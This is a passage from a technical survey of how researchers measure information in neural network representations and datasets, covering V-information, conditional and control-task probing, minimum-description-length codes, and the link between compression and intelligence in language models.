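| Entailment | 1.188 | 1.130 | 0.573 | 0.032 | 0.415 |
| Neutral | 1.064 | 0.984 | 0.553 | −0.016 | 0.177 |
| Contradiction | 1.309 | 1.224 | 0.585 | −0.016 | 0.298 |

Shuffling the words in SNLI removed less than a tenth of the usable information, although word order often determines what a sentence implies. The hypothesis alone provided about half of the information, even though the task is to judge how two sentences relate. A high score on SNLI could therefore reflect much less understanding than the task seems to require. In the hate-speech dataset, the full posts contained 0.724 bits of information that BERT could use, and 0.490 bits remained after the researchers deleted everything except 50 potentially offensive words.

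Later researchers have used pointwise values for similar purposes. *Quality over Quantity* (2025) proposes using them to choose which examples to keep when shrinking a training set. *The Gray Area* (2026) uses them to measure how hard Reddit moderation decisions are to predict from the comments. It trains RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, on four-fifths of the comments at a time and scores the rest. It uses label frequencies as the baseline, which avoids training a second model.

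Frey and Ethayarajh applied the method to more than six million product listings on the online marketplace Etsy. They had GPT-5-mini decide whether to select or pass over each product, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to predict these decisions with and without the listing's text. Listings from before the release of ChatGPT had 0.645 bits of usable information about the decision, out of a possible 1 bit, and later listings had 0.143 bits more. Having GPT-5-mini rephrase old listings added only 0.019 bits.

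For human readers, a separate survey estimated a change of −0.015 bits, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.044 to 0.014. The same listings had thus become more informative for one kind of reader but not detectably so for humans. The study is observational, so it does not establish that ChatGPT caused the change.

### Subtracting what a baseline explains

In Ethayarajh and colleagues' experiments, the input is a text, and the reader is a model trained on the task. The result measures how hard the dataset is for that type of model. To study what a trained model's activations contain, researchers instead use the activations as the input and a set of simple probes as the reader.

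Pimentel and colleagues tried to measure what activations add to a word's identity by comparing a probe of the activations with a separate probe of the word alone. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, found that this kind of comparison can miss useful context information in the activations if they have lost some information about the word.

In an extreme example from Hewitt, a probe given only the words tags 75% of a sentence correctly but makes a mistake on "record", which can be a noun or a verb. A second probe, given a representation that encodes only the cases where a word does not have its most common tag, gets 25% right. A probe given both the words and the representation gets everything right, which is 25 percentage points better than the words alone. But comparing the second probe with the first gives −50 points, as if the representation were worthless.

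Conditional probing makes this second comparison. One probe receives the baseline $B$ together with the activations $R$, and the other receives the baseline together with a list of zeros. The difference between their losses estimates conditional V-information:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to Y\mid B)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B,R)$$

The activations no longer need to contain what the baseline already provides. If a version of optional ignorance holds for several inputs, the true value cannot be negative, because the reader could always ignore the activations.

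Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes on ELMo, an early language model with one layer of context-free word vectors and two further layers that take account of context. The word vectors served as the baseline. These are the results for four properties, in bits:

| Property | Separate probes, layer 1 | Separate probes, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
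| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Earlier researchers had found more grammatical information in layer 1 than in layer 2. Conditional probing cut the difference for parts of speech from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, which means that much of the difference arose because layer 2 had lost information about the words themselves. For grammatical relations, the difference fell from 0.18 to 0.13 bits.

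Small differences in this table need some caution. In theory, the conditional figure can never be lower than the one from separate probes, because a reader with both inputs could ignore the baseline. But for sentiment in layer 1 it is lower, 0.17 against 0.18, so the estimates contain errors that could matter when two layers differ by only 0.02 bits.

The pattern was clearer in RoBERTa-base, which has twelve layers above its word vectors. With separate probes, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that information from context persisted much deeper into the network, and that the part that faded was what the word vectors already provided. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning did not change the pattern across layers.

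Ethayarajh and colleagues used the same idea to check whether the 50 offensive words predicted hate-speech labels only because they made a post sound negative. With the post's sentiment as the baseline, the words still provided 0.482 of their 0.490 bits, so sentiment explained almost none of their predictive power.

### How much there was to find

Conditional V-information can drop because the model's activations have become less useful or because the input itself contains less usable information. Garg (2026) separates these causes in *How High Is 0.6?* by adding an upper reference point. The floor is what a simple baseline can predict, the ceiling is what can be predicted from the full input, and the headroom is the difference between them.

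Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies into one estimate. Each study reported an effect and the amount of sampling error in it, but Garg hid the real variation between studies from the models. To weight the studies correctly, a model had to infer this variation from the reported effects. Garg probed the activations for the studies' combined precision, which depends on this variation, and compared the result with a baseline that used only the reported sampling errors.

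Garg then tested the models on data in which sampling error was the main source of variation. The gain from the activations, measured in $R^2$ with linear probes, fell from 0.58 to 0.31, while the headroom fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The activations still provided about 95% of the available gain, so the lower score mostly reflected less informative data rather than a loss in what the models represented. However, the models' final estimates became much worse, with errors 12 to 15 times as large as before in all but the smallest model.

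This calculation needs a good estimate of the ceiling. Garg could compute the exact limits in this artificial task, but elsewhere researchers have to estimate them by training predictors on the input. If those predictors are too weak, the ceiling comes out too low and the model appears to recover too large a share. Garg also reexamined four studies, which claimed that language models represent geography, Othello board positions, whether a statement is true, and users' demographic traits, respectively. Some claims held up against a floor computed from the input text, but the text itself largely explained others.

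### Comparing two networks

Conditional V-information can also show whether one network's activations offer anything that another's lack. Researchers often test this by stitching, in which they pass one network's activations through a small trained connector into the later layers of another. Almudévar and Ortega proved that the increase in loss, compared with the second network's loss on its own activations, is a conditional V-information if we count any decrease as zero. The reader here is the connector together with the second network's later layers. The result can differ when the networks swap roles, so a fair comparison needs both directions.

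They also measured how well a reader could reconstruct one layer's activations from another's, scoring each pair of layers by the lower $R^2$ of the two directions. They made 12,459 comparisons between layers from 58 trained image models, using three families of predictors. The strictest family could essentially only rotate the activations, the next could also rescale them, and the last could apply any linear map plus a constant shift.

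Similarity rose with each larger family in every comparison. In simple fully connected networks, two popular similarity measures, CKA and RSA, closely tracked the score from the middle family, with $R^2$ values of 0.937 and 0.912. A third, SVCCA, tracked it less well, at 0.650. The experiments did not include transformers, so these figures may not carry over to language models. The effect of enlarging the family, however, follows from the definition, because two layers that look different to a reader who can only rotate them may look almost identical to one who can also stretch them.

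## The description-length view, on which ease of extraction counts

V-information assumes we already have the best predictor, but a real probe starts with random weights and has to learn from labelled examples. A high score may therefore reflect the probe's own learning as much as the activations. The description-length view includes the effort of learning in the measurement, so a property that takes less effort to extract counts as better encoded.

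### Probes that learn random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much a probe can learn by itself. They gave each word in the vocabulary one random part-of-speech tag, so if "dog" drew the adverb tag, it counted as an adverb in every sentence. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task and define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

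They probed the first contextual layer of ELMo. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units was marginally more accurate on the real tags, at 97.3%, but it also got 92.8% of the random ones right, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the same kind of probe did better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

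Smaller probes helped. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units reduced accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points and lowered accuracy on the random tags to 80.6%. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it did not reliably help.

Selectivity also complicated the comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer, so the probe may have relied more on word identity there. Later results from conditional probing were consistent with this explanation.

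*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that low selectivity only means we cannot tell whether the probe used relevant structure or something spurious, not that the property is missing. Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task. It gives each word only one tag, even an ambiguous word like "love", so the ideal solution is to memorise every word's tag and guess the most frequent tag for unfamiliar words, which makes the task an odd standard for judging grammar.

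*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports another problem, with a method that extracts the tags by prompting the language model. The method got 74.5% of the random tags right, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random tags is due only to the probe. Activations that make words easy to identify also help with that task.

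### Paying for the predictor

Description length deals with memorisation by charging for it. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations $x_1,\dots,x_n$, while only the sender has the labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$. The sender could transmit a trained probe $\theta$ and then use its predictions to encode the labels. The total length of this two-part code is

$$L(\theta)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{1}{p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)}$$

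A probe that has memorised a separate tag for every word makes the second part short, but it needs a long description, so the first part grows.

Taken literally, this code is impractical for neural networks because their weights take too many bits to send. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, used a probe with about 2 million weights, which would take 66 million bits to send at 32 bits each. Sending the 950,028 tags in their training data without a probe, treating all 45 tags as equally likely, takes only 5.2 million bits.

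The variational code makes the first part cheaper by sending weights only as precisely as the task requires. If a weight could change a good deal without affecting the predictions, its exact value is not worth paying for. The sender and receiver agree in advance on a distribution $\alpha$ over the weights, and training produces another distribution, $\beta$. The codelength is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)+\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\beta}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{1}{p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)}\right]$$

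The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far training has moved the weights from what both parties expected. Voita and Titov's version also prunes units from the probe during training, so they could see how large a network remained.

### Sending the labels without sending the probe

With the prequential code, or online code, the sender doesn't transmit the probe's trained weights. The sender and receiver first agree on the probe's design, its initial weights, the training procedure and the random seed. The sender transmits a first block of labels with a uniform code, which uses the same number of bits for every label. Both parties then train the probe on that block. Because they use the same data and seed, their probes are identical, so the sender can use the probe's predictions to encode the second block. They train again on both blocks, the sender encodes the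 third, and so on until the receiver has every label.

With $K$ possible labels and blocks that end at $t_1<t_2<\dots<t_S=n$, the codelength is

$$L=t_1\log_2 K+\sum_{s=1}^{S-1}\ \sum_{i=t_s+1}^{t_{s+1}}\log_2\frac{1}{p_{\theta_s}(y_i\mid x_i)}$$

where $\theta_s$ is the probe after training on the first $t_s$ labels. The probe always predicts labels it has not yet seen, so memorising old ones helps only if they are relevant to the new ones.

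Suppose we want to send 800 yes-no labels using the activations of two models, A and B. After training on all 800, both probes are 99% accurate on new examples and need an average of 0.1 bits per label. They got there at different speeds:

| Labels in the block | Labels already seen | A, bits per label | A, bits for the block | B, bits per label | B, bits for the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
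| 100 | 0 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.6 | 120 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.1 | 40 | 0.3 | 120 |
| Total | | | 180 | | 430 |

Encoding the labels would take 800 bits without a probe. A probe on A's activations reduces this to 180 bits, and a probe on B's reduces it to 430, a difference that does not show up in the final accuracy.

If the receiver had been given the finished probe for free, the labels would have cost about 80 bits with either model. Voita and Titov treat the excess, here 100 bits for A and 350 for B, as the cost of the probe, even though the sender never transmitted one. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, put this interpretation on firmer ground. They call the excess over the final model's codelength on its own training labels the regret. They proved that, on average, it is at least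 as large as the description length of the trained weights, measured against the weights that the same training procedure tends to produce on those inputs. (Donoway and colleagues subtract the final model's loss on new examples instead, which gives excess description length.)

The proof requires a network that fits its training labels well but has not memorised them so thoroughly that the labels can be inferred from the weights. Nobody can check this condition directly for a realistic network, so Yang and colleagues tested a consequence. Across 540 image classifiers, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test performance. In a second experiment with 99 classifiers, three that had barely learned their task had negative regret, even though a length cannot be negative.

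### Real tags, random tags and untrained networks

Voita and Titov repeated the control task on ELMo with both codes, counting its word vectors as layer 0. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Each cell gives the result for the real tags and then for the random ones, with codelengths in kilobits (thousands of bits) for the whole training set:

| Layer | Accuracy, real / random | Variational code, real / random | Online code, real / random |
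|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

In layer 1, the probe's accuracies on real and random tags were less than 6 points apart, but the random tags took more than five times as many bits. The variational code used about 0.09 bits per real tag and 0.5 per random tag, including the bits needed to describe the probe. In layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags, presumably because it can look up a memorised tag from the word vector alone, while real tags sometimes depend on the rest of the sentence. Both codes were still shorter for the real tags.

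The pruned probes suggest that the extra bits went into describing a larger probe. For the real tags in layer 1, training kept 55 of the 1,000 units entering the probe's second stage and 35 of the 1,000 entering its third. For the random tags, it kept 272 and 260.

Some of this gap has nothing to do with ELMo, because any code must include the arbitrary tag assigned to each word. If the vocabulary has 10,000 words and each random tag has an entropy of 4 bits, the tags take at least 40,000 bits on average to encode, however good the activations are. The comparison of real with random tags therefore shows that codelength increases when labels must be memorised. Comparing layers or models on the same labels is a safer way to judge the activations themselves.

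Voita and Titov also checked whether their results depended on the probe. They tried ten settings, with one or two hidden layers of 50, 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 units each. In layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of the ten settings, but both codelengths were shorter for the real tags in all ten. In layer 1, the real tags had variational codelengths of 82 to 85 kilobits and online codelengths of 87 to 96. Online codelengths for the random tags varied more, from 477 to 790 kilobits. The order of the tasks by codelength was therefore very stable across probes, although the number of bits was not always stable.

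The random seed also affected which layer had the higher accuracy. With one seed, layer 1 scored 97.48% and layer 2 scored 97.31%, but with another, layer 1 scored 97.38% and layer 2 scored 97.48%. Across five seeds, the layers' codelengths stayed well apart and in the same order.

A second experiment replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random matrices. Mutual information may not distinguish such a network from a trained one, so this is a useful test of description length. The experiment covered seven tasks. Here are the results for layer 1, with online codelengths in kilobits:

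| Task | Accuracy, trained / untrained | Word vectors alone | Untrained layer | Trained layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8% / 95.7% | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Type of phrase | 86.4% / 77.6% | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Grammatical relation | 94.0% / 90.3% | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Named entity | 95.0% / 93.5% | 40 | 35 | 27 |
| Semantic role (who did what) | 91.9% / 84.4% | 381 | 365 | 212 |
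| Whether two phrases corefer | 92.9% / 90.7% | 60 | 65 | 51 |
| Relation between two nouns | 75.2% / 69.1% | 15.9 | 11.8 | 8.8 |

Training shortened the code for every task. For parts of speech, a 2-point gap in accuracy corresponds to a code about a third shorter.

The two codes mostly gave similar results, which surprised Voita and Titov because earlier work on images had found the variational code much worse. One exception was coreference in layer 2, where the online code was shorter for the trained network than for the untrained one (55 kilobits against 65), but the variational code was slightly shorter for the untrained network (54.3 against 56.8). The codes also ranked layers 1 and 2 differently for named entities and for relations between nouns.

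Ordinary accuracy may be enough for some comparisons. In *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) wanted to know only whether one set of activations held more linguistic information than another of the same size. They used ordinary probes, citing earlier work on a family of small language models that found the same trends with accuracy as with description length.

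### When the ranking depends on the amount of data

Codelength is the total number of bits needed to encode all the labels, so it depends on how many labels there are. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) showed in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* that the number of labels can change which representation has the shortest codelength. They plot a probe's loss on new examples against the number of training examples. Accuracy on a given dataset corresponds to one point on this curve, mutual information depends on the loss the curve approaches with unlimited data, and the prequential codelength is the area under the curve up to the size of the dataset.

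One of their examples uses strings of random bits, each labeled by whether the number of ones at certain secret positions is odd or even. One representation is a copy of the label that is sometimes wrong, and the other is the original string. Suppose the copy is wrong 10% of the time and the string has 100 bits. The probe can use the copy almost immediately, but each label still takes 0.47 bits to encode because of the errors. The string doesn't help the probe until it has seen about 100 examples, when it can solve for the secret positions and predict every later label perfectly. Encoding 100 labels therefore takes about 47 bits with the copy and 100 with the string, while encoding 1,000 labels takes about 469 bits with the copy and still only about 100 with the string.

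Whitney and colleagues therefore ask the researcher to state a target loss $\varepsilon$ that counts as solving the task. Surplus description length is the part of the area that lies above the target:

$$\mathrm{SDL}(\varepsilon)=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\max\big(0,\ L(i)-\varepsilon\big)$$

Here $L(i)$ is the expected loss on a new example after training on $i$ examples. Once the loss reaches the target and stays there, further data add nothing, so the result no longer depends on the size of the dataset. With a target of 0.1 bits, the string has a surplus description length of about 90 bits, while the copy's is infinite because it never reaches the target. With a target of 0.5 bits, the copy's is much lower than the string's. The researcher still has to make a choice, but it is now about how good a predictor needs to be, which people can argue about sensibly.

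The same reversal happened with part-of-speech tags in ELMo. These figures are in nats, with a target loss of 0.1 nats per label:

| Measure | Number of labels | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codelength | 461 | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| Codelength | 474,838 | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
| Surplus description length | 461 | over 479 | over 529 | over 562 |
| Surplus description length | 474,838 | over 40,883 | 2,765 | 7,070 |

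A researcher with 461 labels would have concluded from codelength that the context-free word vectors were best. Surplus description length gives only lower bounds at that size, so the researcher can tell that none of the probes has reached the target yet. Whitney and colleagues also propose a simpler measure, the number of examples needed to reach the target, which was about 238,000 for layer 1.

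Both measures depend on the training procedure. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, got much shorter codes for several image datasets than earlier researchers had with the same images and labels, partly by updating one network continually and replaying old examples instead of working block by block. A prequential codelength is thus an upper limit on the shortest description, and a better way to train the probe can always lower it.

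### Which capabilities help to explain a dataset

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *Rissanen Data Analysis*, turned the method on datasets. They named it after Jorma Rissanen, who introduced the principle of minimum description length. Their question was whether some capability $f$, such as the ability to break a question into parts, helps with a task. They add the output of $f$ to each input $x$ and compare codelengths. The capability helps if

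$$L(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n},f)<L(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n})$$

They checked the method on questions about computer-generated images, such as whether there are more cubes than spheres. Giving the model both counts shortened the code, as expected.

They then took up a dispute about HotpotQA, a set of questions that people wrote to require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. Some researchers had found that answering subquestions first helped, but others doubted it. Perez and colleagues found that answering subquestions first shortened the code with every method of generating subquestions they tried. The benefit was greatest when the model had learned something about the task but was still making many mistakes. It shrank as training data accumulated, so studies that tested only fully trained models could easily have missed it.

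They also tested 10,000 examples from a version of SNLI with human explanations. Marking the words that mattered in each example shortened the code. Adding a written explanation also shortened it, but by less. This does not quite show that reasoning helps, because an explanation of the right answer can more or less state it. For example, when one sentence describes a couple dancing in a crowd and the other says they are dancing alone, the explanation reads "Being in a crowd means not alone."

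For this experiment, Perez and colleagues reduced the influence of any single model by training ten and using whichever gave the shortest code for the next block. The sender has to specify which model that is, but this adds only 27 bits in total, because there are nine blocks and the first needs no model. Other researchers could do the same with probes.

### Recent uses

Researchers still use both methods. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control task to activations from a model's written reasoning. Its probes predict whether transplanting an activation will help the model solve a problem. Early activations work more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. The researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 main probes did better on the real labels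 than on the shuffled labels.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, used the online code to measure how easily a probe can extract a person's gender from a model's activations for their biography. In the last layer of BERT-large, the code was 23 times shorter than a uniform one. Retraining the model on text with neutral words in place of gendered ones cut this to 12 times, the largest improvement they found. Gender was still very easy to extract, since the code grew only from 0.04 to 0.08 bits per label, out of a possible 1. Extra dropout after the original training improved BERT-base's scores on three tests of biased output but made gender slightly easier to extract from the last layer, a change that can't be seen from the outputs alone.

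The opposite can also happen. In *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026) gave sine waves to a small version of the time-series forecasting model Chronos and probed it for whether the frequency was above or below various thresholds. In the model's internal layers, the codes for the real labels were close to zero in length, while random labels took more bits than a uniform code. But when the model continued the waves itself, it was accurate mainly up to about 25 cycles per second, and its output collapsed above 130.

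## The compression view, on which better compression is greater intelligence

Researchers who use probes measure codelength for one property at a time, such as a word's part of speech. The compression view also uses codelength to measure a model as a whole, and holds that the fewer bits a model needs to encode a broad range of data, the more intelligent it is. Although the link between compression and prediction is exact, it is much less certain that better prediction means greater intelligence.

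### Turning predictions into compressed files

Arithmetic coding turns any model that predicts the next symbol into a program that compresses files without losing data. It represents each message as an interval between 0 and 1, and gives longer intervals to messages to which the model assigns higher probability.

Suppose we want to send the two-letter message "BC" in an alphabet of A, B and C. For the first letter, the model gives A a probability of 1/2 and B and C 1/4 each. A gets the section from 0 to 0.5, B from 0.5 to 0.75, and C from 0.75 to 1. The letter is B, so we keep its section and divide it again. After a B, the model gives A and B 1/4 each and C 1/2, so C gets the upper half, from 0.625 to 0.75. That section contains exactly the numbers whose binary digits begin 0.101, so we send 101. The receiver uses the same model to make the same divisions, and finds that 101 falls in B's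 section and then in C's.

The model gave this message a probability of 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, so its codelength is 3 bits. Sections rarely line up exactly with binary digits, but Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) explain in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that rounding adds less than 2 bits to the entire message.

A compressor can also be converted into a predictor. If adding a symbol to a file makes the compressed version $\ell$ bits longer, we can give that symbol a probability proportional to $2^{-\ell}$. Delétang and colleagues used the compression program gzip in this way to fill in the missing halves of photographs. The results were much noisier than those from a language model.

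### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ and then stops:

$$K_U(x)=\min_p\{\ell(p): U(p)=x\}$$

Here $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and $U$ is a universal machine, one that can run any program. A short program can print a million digits of π, so their complexity is low, even though gzip compresses them no better than random digits. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list of results.

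No method can compute this quantity for every string. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that outputs $x$, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and we can't always tell them apart from programs that will eventually stop and output $x$. Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The KoLMogorov Test*, trace the difficulty to the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a program will stop, which no general method can solve. The length of any program that does output $x$ is an upper limit on the complexity of $x$. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a language model's codelength for $x$ is also an upper limit, up to a constant.

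This constant comes from the choice of machine. A program written for machine $V$ can run on machine $U$ if we add an interpreter, so

$$K_U(x)\le K_V(x)+c_{UV}$$

where $c_{UV}$ is the length of the interpreter and does not depend on $x$. For a very long file, the constant hardly matters. For a short sequence, the interpreter may be longer than all the programs we want to compare, so the choice of machine can decide which of two sequences counts as simpler. If the description relies on a language model, an ordinary computer also needs the model, which can take up more than a hundred gigabytes.

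### Intelligence as reward, comprehension, compression or learning

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they give an agent $\pi$ the score

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

where $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, and the sum covers all computable environments with bounded total reward. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The agent earns its score through reward, so it needs compression only as a means of predicting what its actions will do. The score inherits the uncomputability of $K$, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from it is not straightforward.

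The weights are also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Hernández-Orallo (2026) objects in *Artificiality's First Exam* that simple, uninteresting environments dominate the sum.

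Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado had proposed their own C-test in 1998. The C stands for comprehension, which they treated as finding the predominant pattern in the evidence. People or machines taking the test continue sequences of letters, and the difficulty of each sequence is its Levin complexity:

$$Kt(x)=\min_p\{\ell(p)+\log_2\tau(p): U(p)=x\}$$

where $\tau(p)$ is the number of steps the program takes. Charging for time makes the quantity computable, because a program that runs long enough can no longer be the cheapest.

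Each sequence must also have only one defensible continuation. The test excludes "a, b, b, c, c", because the next letter could be c (one a, two b's, three c's) or d (one a, then every letter twice). *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), also by Legg and Hutter, calls the C-test the only formal definition of intelligence they knew of that had produced a usable test. It also mentions the criticism that the test is static, since the sequences do not change in response to what the test-taker does.

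The Hutter Prize, which Hutter launched in 2006, rewards entrants for compressing an extract of English Wikipedia, now the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy. It is based on the theory that learning to compress human knowledge well leads to intelligence. The size of the decompression program counts towards the total, so nobody can win by storing the text in the program.

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The definition accounts for the range of tasks, how much they differ from what the system has met before, and the system's built-in knowledge and experience. A chess program trained on a billion games may beat someone who learned the rules last month, but the person acquired their skill from far less experience. Chollet's formal definition uses program lengths, but it measures efficient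 learning, and better compression alone does not raise a system's score.

Chollet also created the ARC puzzles, in which a solver must work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy on ARC differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. Hernández-Orallo notes that the test does not actually use Chollet's formal definition, since people designed most of the puzzles by hand and judged their difficulty by human performance.

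The latest version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), measures how many actions a system needs to solve an environment it has never seen. A system beats the test if its action efficiency, averaged over a private set of environments, is at least as high as that of humans. The action count doesn't include a model's training data, so a high score does not show that the model acquired its skills efficiently in Chollet's sense.

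### Text models that compress images and sound

Delétang and colleagues tested whether models trained mainly on text could compress other data. They used arithmetic coding with Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. These are the compressed sizes as percentages of the original:

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the compressor's size |
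|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 (general-purpose) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG (for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC (for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Small transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

Chinchilla compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. (The paper's abstract reports even better results for it, 43.4% and 16.4%.) The small transformer, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the images and speech. Chinchilla had apparently learned to pick up patterns in whatever data it was given, a more general ability than knowing English.

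The result reverses when the model's own size is counted, and the small transformer compresses text best. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, far more than the one gigabyte of data being compressed. It saves 24 percentage points more than gzip, so it would have to compress about 580 gigabytes of similar text to make up for its size.

Whether to count the model's size as part of the compressed length depends on the question. Kolmogorov complexity and the Hutter Prize both require it. A prequential code would avoid sending the weights, but it requires repeated training, which takes a great deal of computation at this scale. Researchers who only want to compare language models usually ignore their size. As a compromise, *Information Capacity* (2025) judges compression relative to the computation a model needs.

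Compressing unfamiliar data well also seems to require a large model. *DualComp* (2025) reports that a pretrained Llama model with a billion parameters needed 5.18 bits per byte on one set of photographs, compared with 8 for uncompressed data. A small compressor built for images needed 2.35 on another set.

### Bits per character and benchmark scores

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested whether language models that compress text better also score higher on benchmarks. They compared 31 models from many organisations, including the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek families, on 12 benchmarks. They measured compression on web pages, GitHub code and mathematics papers, with about 100 million characters or more of each, and used recent text to reduce the chance that the models had seen it in training. They measured in bits per character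 because models split text into tokens of different lengths, so bits per token would not be comparable.

The correlation between average bits per character and average benchmark score was −0.93, where −1 would mean that every point fell on a straight line. Scores typically differed from the fitted line by 3.1 percentage points. Within each of the three areas (knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics), the correlation was about −0.95.

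These correlations were much weaker when the text did not suit the skill being tested, as when the researchers compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. The researchers also left the three Qwen models out of the mathematics calculation, because the models scored higher than their compression predicted and a separate check suggested that their training data included benchmark questions. Leaving them out was reasonable, but it made the fit look closer. If such contamination is common, compression may be a more trustworthy measure than benchmark scores, since fresh text is easier to find than fresh exam questions.

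The study covered only fairly capable base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. It also covered only short and medium-length texts.

*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the coding comparison with newer models and found no clear correlation on the original three Python benchmarks. This was partly because of answer formatting. On one benchmark, the grading software could not extract any code from 136 of StarCoder2-3B's answers. After a short training run on answer formats, that number fell to one.

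The researchers gave all the models this training and tested them on a broader set of tasks and programming languages. Bits per character then had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the average score. This relationship is a curve on which each further reduction in bits per character goes with a larger rise in the score, and the earlier straight line may have been only part of that curve. The fit was worse for individual tasks, especially fixing bugs, and for the database language SQL.

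### After instruction tuning

Compression is a poorer guide to intelligence in models that have had further training after the base stage, which are the models almost everyone uses. Huang and colleagues excluded them because they are no longer trained to predict arbitrary text. *Float8@2bits* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B Instruct compresses web text slightly worse than its predecessor, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct (2.78 bits per token against 2.75), but scores higher on average across four benchmarks (78.9% against 75.9%). On difficult science questions, it scores almost 9 points higher.

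Base-model compression does not reliably predict performance after fine-tuning either. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) compares 50 variants of a billion-parameter model and finds that perplexity, another way of expressing cross-entropy, is a misleading predictor of which variant will do better after fine-tuning. Other measures cut the prediction error by more than half.

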